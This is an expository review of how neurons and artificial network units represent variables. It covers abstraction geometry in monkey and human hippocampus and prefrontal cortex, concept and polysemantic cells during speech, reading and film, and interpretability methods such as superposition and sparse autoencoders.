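*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) uses two measures to describe this difference. *Shattering dimensionality* is the accuracy of a linear readout, averaged over all the ways to split the conditions into two equal groups. Code C scores 100%. Code B scores 100% on two of the three splits and, if the readout is at chance on the third, averages 83%. *Cross-condition generalisation performance* is a readout's accuracy on conditions left out of its training, averaged over the different choices of which to leave out. For both the picture and the border, it is 100% in code B and 50% in code C. Both codes would score 100% on the usual test with held-out trials, because those trials come from the same conditions as the training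 trials.

Bernardi and colleagues call a variable abstract if its cross-condition generalisation is significantly better than it would be with the conditions at random positions. They also calculate a parallelism score, which compares the directions in which activity moves when the variable changes. In code B, replacing the cup with a key adds 5 to each neuron's activity whatever the border, so the two directions are parallel and the score is 1. In code C, the same change raises neuron 1's activity when the border is blue and lowers it when the border is red. The two directions are at right angles, so the score is 0.

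High dimensionality tends to worsen generalisation, but a population can have a good deal of both. Suppose code B gains a third neuron that fires at 2 spikes per second to a key with a red border and is otherwise silent. This lifts one corner of the square slightly out of the plane. A linear readout can now make all three divisions if the noise is small, and readouts for the picture and the border still generalise. The mouse hippocampus may combine high dimensionality and generalisation in a similar way. Boyle, Posani and colleagues (2024) found high-dimensional patterns for familiar littermates in an area called CA2, which help store memories of those littermates. The patterns were also shifted to a different location in the space, so a readout could detect familiarity in general.

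### Hidden reversals in monkeys

Bernardi and colleagues looked for this kind of geometry in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey held down a button and saw one of four fractal patterns. It had to release the button for two of the patterns and keep holding it for the other two. A correct response earned a drink for two of the patterns and nothing for the others, but a mistake on an unrewarded pattern led to a delay and a repeat of the trial. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to all four patterns reversed without warning, and so did the reward for two of them. Nothing on the screen showed which set of rules, or context, was in force, except for a colored frame on a few trials, which the team excluded.

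The monkeys usually got the first trial after a reversal wrong. They then did better than chance on patterns they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they were not relearning each pattern separately.

Four patterns in two contexts make eight conditions, which differ in context, value (whether a correct response earned a drink) and action. The team tested all 35 ways to split these conditions into two groups of four. They looked first at activity just before the monkey could respond to a new pattern, when the neurons could represent only the previous trial, and then at activity after the pattern appeared.

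| Area | Neurons | Abstract before the pattern | Abstract after the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 629 | Context, value | Context, value, action |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 414 | Context, value, action | Value, action |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 335 | Context, value, action | Value, action, and context very weakly |

A readout could decode nearly all 35 splits in every area. Shattering dimensionality was between 70% and 75% before the pattern appeared and close to 90% afterwards. Very few splits were abstract, though. After the pattern appeared, a readout for context in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was right on about 90% of held-out trials, but its cross-condition generalisation was at chance. Context was represented there much as the picture is in code C.

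Neurons that responded to only one variable were rare, and the abstract variables did not depend mainly on them. The team also simulated populations whose eight conditions lay at the corners of a box, adjusting the lengths of its sides until context, value and action generalised as well as they did in the monkeys. The simulated populations had lower shattering dimensionality than the real ones, so the real arrangement is more like a distorted box. The 2013 recordings from prefrontal cortex had already shown the high dimensionality, but not the orderly arrangement of some variables within it.

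Cross-condition generalisation for context was lower before trials the monkeys got wrong than before those they got right, by 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and about 7 in each of the other areas. Ordinary decoding of context also fell, by 5 to 7 points, but the margin of error was much wider and the drop was not significant. Bernardi and colleagues contrast the two results. Because both measures fell, however, the monkeys' mistakes may have followed a general weakening of the context signal and not specifically a change in its geometry.

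### Patients who worked out the rule

The monkeys had mastered their task before the recordings began. To see the geometry form, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) gave a similar task to 17 patients with epilepsy who were new to it (*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*). The figures here come from the manuscript version in Courellis's 2025 dissertation, *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations*.

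Patients saw one of four pictures (a person, a macaque, a fruit or a car) and pressed a left or right button. A correct answer earned 25 cents for some pictures and 5 cents for others. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct button for every picture reversed without notice. A patient who understood this could work out the answers for all four pictures after one mistake.

The patients completed 42 sessions. The team excluded six in which patients performed at chance even on ordinary trials, and divided the other 36 by performance after a reversal. A session counted as showing inference if the patient did better than chance on the first new picture after the initial mistake. In sessions without inference, patients still learned the correct buttons in each context, but they didn't use one mistake to update their responses to the other pictures.

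The eight conditions could again be split evenly in 35 ways. One split groups together pictures that share a button. These groups stay the same in both contexts because all the answers reverse together. The table shows which variables were abstract in sessions with inference, after the picture appeared.

| Area | Neurons | Abstract variables |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 494 | Context, pairing |
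| Amygdala | 889 | Pairing |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 463 | Pairing |
| Dorsal anterior cingulate cortex | 310 | None |
| Presupplementary motor area | 269 | Response |
| Ventral temporal cortex | 269 | Pairing and other groupings of the pictures |

In sessions without inference, neither context nor pairing was abstract in the hippocampus. Average accuracy over all 35 splits in the hippocampus was also higher with inference (62%) than without (57%), so the hippocampus gained some dimensionality along with the abstract variables.

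When pictures were compared two at a time, a readout could tell the contexts apart about equally well in both kinds of session, with 63% accuracy without inference and 67% with it. But a readout trained on one picture worked on another only in sessions with inference. Hippocampal neurons distinguished the contexts differently for each picture in sessions without inference, while in sessions with it, a change of context tended to move a neuron's firing in the same direction for more of the pictures. On a scale from 0 (no consistency) to 4 (the same direction for all four pictures), the average rose from 1.8 to 2.9.

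When the team removed every neuron whose firing on its own showed a significant main effect of context, the remaining population still represented context in an abstract form, so a small group of "context neurons" does not explain this result. Someone who labelled neurons one at a time and kept only those with a clear context label would have discarded neurons from which context could still be decoded.

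When patients answered incorrectly in these sessions, context was harder to decode, and its directions for different pictures were no longer significantly parallel. This links the geometry to successful performance, but nobody altered the geometry to test whether inference would fail. The sessions with and without inference also came largely from different patients and neurons. Hippocampal firing rates were 60% lower in sessions with inference, mostly because a few sessions without it were unusually active. Excluding those sessions did not change the geometry results.

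### After verbal instruction

After the first session, the experimenter told every patient to notice which pictures had the same correct response, because those pictures' answers usually changed together. The break between sessions averaged about four minutes. The second session used new pictures, so the patients had to learn the correct buttons again.

Five patients made the inference only after these instructions. A readout could not decode context from their hippocampal neurons in the first session. It could in the second, and context was then abstract by both measures, though cross-condition generalisation was only just significant. Four patients heard the same instructions but still did not make the inference, and a readout could not decode context from their hippocampal neurons in either session. Three others made the inference from the start, and the directions for context in their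 hippocampus were already parallel in the first session.

Courellis and colleagues conclude that people can reach a similar geometry through experience or through instruction. The data from the five patients are good evidence of a change within minutes, but they don't establish that the instructions caused it. Everyone received the instructions, so an extra session's practice could also explain the change. The samples were also small, with 75 hippocampal neurons from the five patients in the first session and 93 in the second.

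The results differ from those in monkeys in two ways. First, context was abstract in all three areas of the monkeys' brains before the pattern appeared, but in the patients it was strong only in the hippocampus. The team suggests that context may first appear in the hippocampus and spread to the cortex with long training. Second, after the picture appeared, the patients' hippocampus also represented the pairing in abstract form, whereas the monkeys' represented the action. In both tasks, the correct action follows from the pairing and the context by an exclusive-or rule, so a population that arranges the conditions neatly by pairing and context cannot also make the action abstract, and testing only the action in patients would have missed the abstract representation of the pairing.

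### Self, prey, predator and gaze

Those experiments used variables with two values. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) studied continuous positions in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*. Their 21 patients used a joystick to chase prey around a screen. Many trials had two prey, and the patient could choose which to pursue. For five patients, some trials also included a predator that chased them.

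The team recorded 726 hippocampal neurons. Of these, 30% followed the position of the patient's own avatar, 26% that of the prey the patient eventually caught and 19% that of the other prey. Of the 176 neurons recorded in the version with a predator, 33% followed the predator's position. Many neurons followed several of these positions, usually with a different map for each, so a burst of firing from one neuron could mean that any of several things had moved.

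At the population level, the maps lay mostly in different directions. The ten directions that captured 71% of the variation in the avatar's maps captured only 10% to 13% of the variation in those for the prey and predator. But the maps also shared some structure. A readout trained to tell whether the avatar was on the left or right of the screen was correct 73% of the time when the team applied it to the activity for the chosen prey. In patients whose eye movements the team tracked, a readout trained on where they were looking was correct 79% of the time for the avatar and 62% for the chosen prey.

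For the prey that the patient ignored, the avatar readout was right only 32% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was systematically wrong because the map for this prey was roughly a mirror image of the avatar's. An observer who used the readout without knowing which animal the activity referred to would often report the wrong side. The team did not have enough data to test the predator.

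During a chase, the avatar, the chosen prey and the patient's gaze are often close together, so a readout could seem to transfer between them when it is only detecting the same position. Chericoni and colleagues fitted the neurons' responses to all the positions at once to separate the effect of each. The evidence for transfer depends on how well this separation worked, and the fitted maps predicted each neuron's firing only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.12.

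### Why such geometry forms

Artificial networks suggest one reason why a brain might develop abstract variables. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, started with five quantities, which might stand for a berry's color, shape and other properties. One network scrambled these into a high-dimensional code from which readouts generalized poorly. A second network learned from this code to make yes-or-no judgments about the original quantities, such as whether a berry was safe to eat.

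When the second network learned only one judgement, the layer before its output kept little except the answer. When it learned eight, readouts trained on half the range of the quantities were more than 90% accurate on the other half, even for judgements the network had never learned. This happened because all the answers depend on the same five numbers, and training strengthens the roughly five directions that are useful for many judgements at once.

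The result depends on the tasks. Johnston and Fusi also divided the space of quantities into a grid and randomly assigned "yes" or "no" to each cell of the grid. Networks trained only on such tasks did not recover the original quantities, because the answers to one task give almost no information about the answers to another. But when a network learned 15 ordinary judgements along with more than 45 grid tasks, its code was still strongly abstract, though somewhat distorted to handle the grid tasks, much like the bent box in the monkeys.

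Abstract geometry of this kind does not identify a unique set of variables. The ordinary judgements divide the space at random angles, so they do not favour colour over an equal mixture of colour and shape, and a readout for either could generalise. An observer might discover that the network represents five quantities without learning which five its designers intended.

### Searching every split

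Cross-condition generalisation is more informative than ordinary decoding, because in the monkeys it singled out a few groupings of the conditions. But the experimenters had designed the task around context, value and action, and had said beforehand that these three interested them. On its own, the method would only be a better way to test variables that someone has already named.

Testing all 35 splits can reveal which variables a network has learned, even to someone who was never told its task, as Bernardi and colleagues showed with a small artificial network. The network learned to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. A readout could decode all 35 splits of the digits almost perfectly from the last hidden layer, but only the two splits that the network had learned generalised significantly better than chance. The same search would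 also have worked in the monkeys' two frontal areas, where context, value and action had the three highest parallelism scores of the 35 splits before the pattern appeared.

This is a real step towards reading a system without labels, but it doesn't reveal what the groups it finds mean. An observer who knew the digits only as conditions 1 to 8, in arbitrary order, would learn which four belonged together but would need to see the pictures to realise that they were the odd numbers. The search also covers only variables that divide the conditions in half, so it would not directly test a variable with three values or one that separates a single condition from the rest.

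The number of even splits grows very quickly with the number of conditions. Sixteen conditions have 6,435 even splits, and the 24 conditions of the monkeys' memory task have about 1.35 million. Some would look abstract by chance, so the observer would need a stricter threshold and more data. Bernardi and colleagues warn of similar growth in the calculation of the parallelism score, which involves trying every way of matching the conditions on one side of a split with those on the other. Eight conditions allow 24 such matchings for each split, and 24 conditions allow 479 million.

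As in the monkeys' memory task, the observer needs someone else to have sorted the trials into conditions. The teams studying these monkeys and patients both used that sorting to combine neurons from different sessions. Without it, they would have had no combined activity patterns in which to search for a square.

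## Neurons during speech, reading and film

Experimenters can sort trials into conditions when they can show the same few pictures dozens of times. Natural speech and film don't repeat like this, since a story contains thousands of words in ever-changing sentences and a film can show several people at once. Recordings made with such material help to test whether neurons are selective in the medial temporal lobe and mixed in prefrontal cortex. Most of the evidence for selectivity came from people looking at pictures that their neurons responded to, and much of the evidence for mixing came from monkeys doing demanding tasks, so the contrast could come from the species or the task instead of the region.

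### Word meanings in prefrontal cortex

Some human prefrontal neurons respond mainly to one category of word. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from 287 neurons in 13 people who were awake during surgery to place deep brain stimulators. The electrodes were in the left prefrontal cortex, a region that includes parts of the brain's language network. Each patient listened to about 131 unrelated sentences containing some 460 different words.

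The team grouped the words by meaning using word embeddings, lists of 300 numbers that a computer program learns from the contexts in which each word appears. "Rain" and "clouds" have similar lists, but "rain" and "dad" do not. The nine resulting groups included actions, food, animals and names. The team then tested whether each neuron fired differently to the words in one group than to all the others.

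Of the 287 neurons, 48 (17%) were selective. In the ten patients recorded with tungsten electrodes, 16 of the 19 selective neurons responded to only one group. But their selectivity was modest, averaging 0.32 on an index from 0 (the same response to every group) to 1 (a response to one group only). So a "food neuron" also responded to many words unrelated to food.

A decoder using the 48 selective neurons identified the group of a new word 36% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. In the tungsten recordings, decoders did about as well with neurons picked at random from the whole population, so neurons that had not passed the test for selectivity also carried the information.

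Sentence context affected the responses too. Seven patients also heard the words in scrambled order, as in "to pirate with in bike took is one". The average selectivity of nine neurons fell from 0.34 in sentences to 0.19 in the scrambled lists. Some of this drop is expected, because the team had chosen these neurons for their selectivity in sentences, and high scores tend to fall when measured again. However, the decoder was right on 26% of the words easiest to predict from the sentence so far, and on only 10% of the hardest.

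The neurons' firing differed more between "sun" and "son" than between words such as "son" and "dad", which sound different but belong to the same group by meaning, so the neurons weren't responding only to sound. If a neuron fires more for food words in sentences but not in scrambled lists, it has nonlinear mixed selectivity for meaning and context, but "food" may still be a fair label for its responses to ordinary speech.

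### Grammar in conversation

The same Boston laboratory later recorded neurons while people were talking. In *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, Cai, Kfir and colleagues (2026) found that some neurons represented parts of speech or the grammatical relations between words, while others followed the structure of the sentence and the transitions between phrases. The neurons' combined activity also reflected the particular sentence a word occurred in.

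The recordings came from eight epilepsy patients during unscripted conversations on many topics, according to NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026). The team aligned the transcripts with the neurons' activity and used language models to look for relationships between the two. Mass General Research Institute's *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech* reports that the signals appeared up to a second before the patient spoke a word.

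These neurons were spread widely across frontal and temporal cortex, although they carried more information about language on the left side. The study therefore doesn't support a simple division between frontal and temporal neurons. It concerns the temporal cortex in general, so it can't show how neurons in the hippocampus or amygdala behave.

The properties of words tend to go together in natural speech, which complicates labels such as "part-of-speech neuron" for the different roles that Cai and colleagues found. A noun often ends a phrase, for example, so a neuron that responds to the ends of phrases will also seem to prefer nouns unless the analysis separates the two. Single neurons can also carry several kinds of information about speech. *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (2026) reports that the same neurons represented speech sounds, syllables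 and words. In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (2026), Nastase, Zada and colleagues argue that the brain handles language in general this way, with each neuron tuned to a mixture of features that changes with context.

### A pronoun and the person it refers to

Concept cells can respond to a person's written name, but a text usually gives the name once and then uses "he" or "she". In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues (2024) recorded hippocampal neurons while patients read. Cells selective for a particular noun fired again when a later pronoun referred to that noun.

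Like the neuron that fired again when the patient compared a strawberry with a tie, such a cell can look mixed or pure depending on which variables researchers use to describe its firing. It fires at "she" only after certain sentences, so it looks mixed if the variables are the word and its context, but it may be responding only to the person the text refers to.

This is good evidence that some hippocampal cells keep their selectivity during reading. It doesn't show how common such cells are, because the finding covers only cells that were already selective for a noun.

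### Podcasts in the hippocampus

A group at Baylor College of Medicine that includes Xinyuan Yan, Melissa Franch, Benjamin Hayden and Sameer Sheth reached a very different view of the hippocampus by analysing neurons without first looking for the item each one responds to most. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) describes recordings of 498 neurons in 15 patients who listened to six podcast stories, totalling 7,346 words and 47 minutes. "Polysemantic" is a term from research on artificial networks for a unit that responds to several unrelated things.

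The team reduced the language model GPT-2's embedding of each noun to 100 numbers and fitted weights to predict each neuron's firing from those numbers. They used the weights to predict how the neuron would respond to 50,000 nouns. The predicted responses typically had several peaks, at nouns with very different meanings. The nouns a neuron preferred tended to be less alike than nouns picked at random.

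Nouns with similar meanings evoked similar patterns of activity across the population of neurons. This match between meaning and activity improved as the team included more neurons, as expected if each neuron carries a little information about many words. Simulated concept cells showed almost no such match, but the simulation followed the model of Waydo and colleagues, which leaves out connections between the things a neuron responds to. Real concept cells often respond to associated people and things, so their activity might reflect some similarities in meaning.

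The neurons' preferences depended on context. In all 15 patients, they differed more between two stories than between two halves of one story. The team also compared three models of each neuron's firing: one with only the current word, one that added the effect of the preceding words, and one in which the preceding words could change the response to the current word. The third model, which fits the standard definition of nonlinear mixed selectivity, usually did best, and about a quarter of the neurons seemed to respond to meaning only in that model.

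Rey and colleagues found almost no effect of context, but the context in their stories didn't change who a person was, whereas the words before "bank" can change its meaning.

The podcasts were also fast, at about one word every 0.4 seconds. If concept cells are as slow to respond to speech as to pictures (about 0.3 seconds), some of the spikes counted for one word may be responses to the word before. This could make a neuron seem to respond to unrelated words. The overlap is less likely to explain the third model's success, because the second model could already account for responses that simply add together.

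Yan and Hayden do not reject concept cells. They suggest that pictures shown one at a time favour dedicated neurons, while fast speech about thousands of things favours shared ones. Neurons may also specialise somewhat during speech. *Single neuron encoding of acoustic and linguistic information in the human hippocampus* (Puffay, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in ten patients listening to six podcasts, hippocampal neurons tended to respond more to either the sound of the speech or its linguistic content.

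### The same meaning in two languages

If hippocampal neurons represent meanings independently of words, they should respond the same way to a word and its translation. The Baylor group tested this in four patients who had spoken both English and Spanish since early childhood. The patients listened to stories, read phrases aloud and had conversations in both languages.

Yan (2026) reports in *The tower that never fell* that only a few percent of neurons responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as "friends" and "amigos". Most had largely unrelated preferences in the two languages. But across the population as a whole, the distances between words were similar in both languages. If the patterns for "cat" and "dog" were close together, so were those for "gato" and "perro".

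Two invented neurons show how this is possible. In English, "cat" makes only neuron 1 fire and "galaxy" only neuron 2. In Spanish, "gato" makes only neuron 2 fire and "galaxia" only neuron 1. The two patterns are equally far apart in both languages, but a label learned in English is wrong in Spanish, and so is the answer of a readout trained in English. Yan compares the real difference between the languages to a rotation, which changes the direction of every pattern but keeps the distances between them.

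Yan warns against generalising from four people and two related languages. The result is also compatible with the existence of concept cells for individual people. Jennifer Aniston has the same name in Spanish, so a neuron that responds to her could do so in both languages even if most neurons' responses to ordinary words change between them.

### Decoding a film

Researchers can use film to test whether the neurons that visibly respond to something are the ones needed to decode it. In *Decoding movie content from neuronal population activity*, Gerken, Darcher and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings of 2,286 medial temporal lobe neurons in patients watching *500 Days of Summer*. They labelled each frame by which main characters were visible, whether the scene was indoors, and whether the film had just cut to another camera angle or scene.

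A neuron counted as responsive if its firing rose reliably after something appeared or the picture changed. Camera cuts evoked responses in 193 of the 373 neurons recorded in the parahippocampal cortex. Across the whole medial temporal lobe, only 46 recorded neurons responded to Summer, the female lead. In the parahippocampal cortex, four neurons responded to outdoor scenes and none to indoor ones.

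The team then trained decoders on the pooled neurons and scored them with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Summer was visible in about half the frames, so the decoder's kappa of 0.31 for her means it was correct about 65% of the time.

| Film content | Kappa, all neurons | Which neurons the decoder needed |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | 0.31 | The wider population; removing the responsive neurons made little difference |
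| Tom, the male lead | 0.23 | The same pattern as for Summer |
| Indoors or outdoors | 0.31 | The same pattern as for Summer |
| Camera cuts | 0.18 | The responsive neurons, which did nearly as well alone as the whole population |
| Scene cuts | 0.20 | The same pattern as for camera cuts |

Gerken and colleagues conclude that the medial temporal lobe uses a population code for characters and locations. But the unresponsive neurons far outnumbered the responsive ones. When the team compared equal numbers of both kinds from the whole medial temporal lobe, the 46 responsive neurons were clearly better at detecting Summer. Within single regions, the two kinds did about equally well.

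The reviews that eLife published with *Decoding movie content from neuronal population activity* raise further doubts. The test counted only increases in firing, so a neuron that fell silent whenever Summer appeared would count as unresponsive. It also didn't check whether neurons that responded to Summer responded to other characters too. One reviewer noted that 50 well-chosen neurons reached a kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.38 for 500, so the useful information was spread unevenly across the population.

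The same reviewer pointed to an earlier experiment with pictures of famous people, in which the unresponsive neurons added nothing to the decoding. The patients probably didn't know the actors in the film, and concept cells respond more readily to familiar people. The film is therefore weak evidence about how the medial temporal lobe represents someone the patient knows well.

Film also makes it easy to overestimate what a decoder can do. When the team assigned frames at random to training and testing, the kappa for Summer was 0.99. It fell to 0.31 when they kept training and test frames at least 32 seconds apart. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the first decoder could succeed by matching each test frame to a neighbour from its training set.

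### What is left of the regional contrast

The neurons known to respond most selectively to individual people are in the medial temporal lobe, and they respond to both a person's picture and name. The recordings from the prefrontal cortex don't rule out similar neurons there. Patients in the study by Jamali and colleagues heard each word only about twice on average, so the team had to combine words into broad groups and could not have identified a neuron that responded to one person.

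Most of the selective prefrontal neurons responded to a single group of words, and many hippocampal neurons responded to words differently depending on the context. These findings don't fit the stronger claim that medial temporal neurons are selective and prefrontal neurons are mixed. Mixed selectivity in prefrontal cortex remains well supported, but it isn't unique to that region.

The material and the analysis can each affect how selective a neuron appears. Suppose a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second for Jackie Chan, 3 for fifty unrelated things and 2 for everything else. A screening session that includes his picture and counts only strong responses will identify it as a Jackie Chan neuron. If the patient instead listens to podcasts that never mention him, a regression with enough data could detect the difference between 2 and 3, and the neuron would seem to respond weakly to fifty unrelated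 words.

To compare the regions fairly, experimenters would have to record from both in the same patients. They could show pictures of people the patients know, then play a story about those people, and analyse both sets of responses in the same way.

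## Artificial systems in which every unit can be recorded

Some of these disagreements persist because researchers can record so little of the brain. In an artificial system, they can record every unit, repeat any input exactly and remove any part, so any difficulties that remain are not due to incomplete recording.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand completely. It ran the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical chip ran an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, are connected. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey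 Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as separate behaviours.

Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is not necessarily specialized for that game, so calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" could be misleading.

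The label is wrong because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of the addition of two binary digits, and a game fails without them if it needs that operation. A fourth game might need it too. Causal tests like the ones on face-selective cortex protect against labelling a neuron that has no effect on behaviour, but not against giving the wrong label to a neuron that does have an effect.

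Recording the transistors' activity worked no better. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and found a few transistors whose "firing" depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. They show five examples, and they knew from the chip's design that none had anything directly to do with that pixel's brightness. The apparent link probably came from differences between stages of the game.

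Jonas and Kording also described the activity of all the chip's transistors as a mixture of six signals, which a computer had found without being told what to look for. Some matched the chip's clock, and another tracked whether the chip was reading or writing memory. This is a partial success at reading a system without labels, although they could recognise the signals only by comparing them with 25 known ones. The signals also explained little about how the chip calculates.

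Unlike a brain, a processor is deterministic, was designed by a small team, and often stops working if it loses one transistor. Jonas and Kording accept these differences, but see little reason to expect methods that fail on a simple chip to work better on a brain. Artificial neural networks are a closer comparison because they learn what their units respond to.

### A Spider-Man unit

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) reported units that resembled concept cells in CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match images with text. They called these units multimodal neurons. Unit 244, in the next-to-last layer of one version of CLIP, responded to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* compares it to the Halle Berry neuron. A unit in an older image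 network responded to photographs of faces but did not respond significantly to drawings of them.

CLIP's "Spider-Man" unit also responded to photographs of real spiders, so its label is too narrow. Goh and colleagues found no unit specific to Jennifer Aniston, but they found one for *Friends* that responded to her. Human concept cells respond to associated items in much the same way. CLIP has no memory of personal events, so a unit can come to respond to a photograph, a drawing and a name without serving such a memory. Quian Quiroga's argument that concept cells serve memory must therefore rest on other evidence, such as their firing during recall.

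Many other units in image networks responded to several things that seemed unrelated. The most famous responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic, a term Yan and Hayden later applied to hippocampal neurons.

### Labels from the strongest examples

To label a unit, researchers often run the network on many inputs and look at the few that activate the unit most. Suppose a unit's activity is 10 for each of twenty sentences about chess and 6 for each of 50,000 sentences about law. Anyone who looks only at the top twenty will call it a chess unit and miss its response to law.

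*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a 2021 experiment that showed how misleading it can be to interpret a unit from the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues took sentences from four collections of text and ranked them by how strongly they activated single units in the language model BERT. For one unit, the top sentences from three of the collections supported three confident descriptions that contradicted each other.

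The team then replaced the units with random directions, each a random weighted sum of all the units. People found a pattern in 82% of the sets of sentences that scored highest on a random direction, compared with 80% for real units and 14% for sentences picked at random. Sentences at the extreme end of any direction tend to lie close together in the network's space, so they resemble each other even if the network doesn't use that direction to represent anything.

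Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several other methods also produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. Their title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard brain-scan analysis found regions in a dead salmon that seemed to respond to human emotions. Researchers therefore need to test a unit's label on new inputs, including ones that activate the unit weakly, and compare it with a random control. Experimenters partly guard against mislabeling concept cells by checking each neuron's response to all the other pictures in the session, but a session includes few of the things a patient knows.

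### Three features in two units

Polysemantic units could arise because a network has to represent more things than it has units. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to do this, though they were unsure how far the result extends to real networks. They treat a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space with one axis per unit. The network's activity is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. With two units, the space is a plane, where only two features can have directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units, so their directions can't all be at right angles.

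*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the colors red, green and blue as directions 120° apart in a plane. The overlap of two directions of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, here −0.5. In coordinates, red is (1, 0), green is about (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is about (−0.5, −0.87). To read a color, one multiplies each unit's activity by the matching coordinate of that color, adds the two results and replaces a negative total with zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit).

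| Colors present, each at strength 10 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Totals for red, green, blue | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 0 | 10, −5, −5 | 10, 0, 0 |
| Green | −5 | 8.7 | −5, 10, −5 | 0, 10, 0 |
| Red and green | 5 | 8.7 | 5, 5, −10 | 5, 5, 0 |
| Red, green and blue | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout recovers a single color exactly and two equal colors at half their strength. Three equal colors cancel out, so no decoder could tell them from darkness. Unequal colors can also cause errors. With red at 10 and green at 2, the totals are 9 for red and −3 for green, so the readout misses the green. If at most two colors were ever present at once, a more complex decoder designed for that limit could recover both amounts exactly.

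Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once, although the units can be active most of the time. Unit 1 responds to all three colors, so none of them is a correct label for it.

The overlap can be much smaller in a large network. For n features in d units, the largest overlap between any two directions, ignoring its sign, is at least

√[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))].

This gives 0.5 for three features in two units, but only 0.03 for 10,000 features in 1,000 units.

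A linear readout can miss a feature that shares a unit with another feature. Suppose the unit's activity is positive for one feature and negative for the other. Shi and colleagues calculate that if the features are independent and equally common, no linear readout can explain more than half the variation in either. If each is present 1% of the time, a readout with a ReLU explains 99% of the variation.

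### Packing and mixing

Superposition and nonlinear mixed selectivity both produce units without simple labels, but they solve different problems. Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has units. A population with nonlinear mixed selectivity can have more neurons than variables, with the extra neurons responding to combinations, like the third neuron that fired only when the light and the tone were both on. In the color example, two units represent three colors, and neither responds specially to a combination. Those two units have linear mixed selectivity by the definitions used for neurons.

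Units can also lack labels without any packing. Code B, for example, carried the picture and the border along perpendicular directions, so turning the axes by 45° would give each variable its own axis. Shi and colleagues don't count such codes as superposition, because the features don't overlap. Mixed responses in the prefrontal cortex or hippocampus are therefore not evidence that the brain packs in more features than it has neurons. Even in trained artificial networks, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity comes from superposition.

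### Unpacking with sparse autoencoders

If a network's features are packed together and only a few are present at a time, a computer might be able to find them by searching for directions that explain the activity a few at a time. This is the idea behind the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the recorded activity of the first. It works as follows:

1. Record the activity h of a layer for a very large number of inputs.
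2. Convert each h into a longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(Eh + b). Each number in z is called a latent.
3. Rebuild the activity from the latents as ĥ = Dz + c, where each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent.
4. Adjust E, b, D and c to make ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …) as small as possible. The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises active latents, so most of them stay at zero.

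Even if the method worked perfectly, it would find the variables without labels, because nobody names the features in advance. A person or a language model would still have to look at the inputs that activate each latent and describe them.

The latents can help correct a biased classifier. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify people's professions from text, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. They found 67 latents in a small language model that affected the classifier's answers. A person inspected them and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on its worst-performing group rose from 24% to 76%. Removing 55 latents at random made no difference.

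It is harder to show that the latents are the network's own features. One test uses a network whose correct variables are known, such as one trained on records of chess games, which has to keep track of the board. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this in 2024, the best autoencoders scored 0.48 out of 1 for how well their latents matched properties of the board. Decoders trained separately for each property scored 0.98, so the information was in the network and the autoencoders had missed much of it. Autoencoders trained on an untrained chess network scored only 0.11, which suggests that the others had captured some of what the trained network had learned.

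An autoencoder can reproduce much of a system's activity without finding the directions that generated it. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Two common types of autoencoder explained about two-thirds of the variation in this activity but recovered only three of the 3,200 directions. Another type recovered nearly all of them. When some directions were used much more often than others, as is likely in real data, the types recovered between 7% and 43% of the directions.

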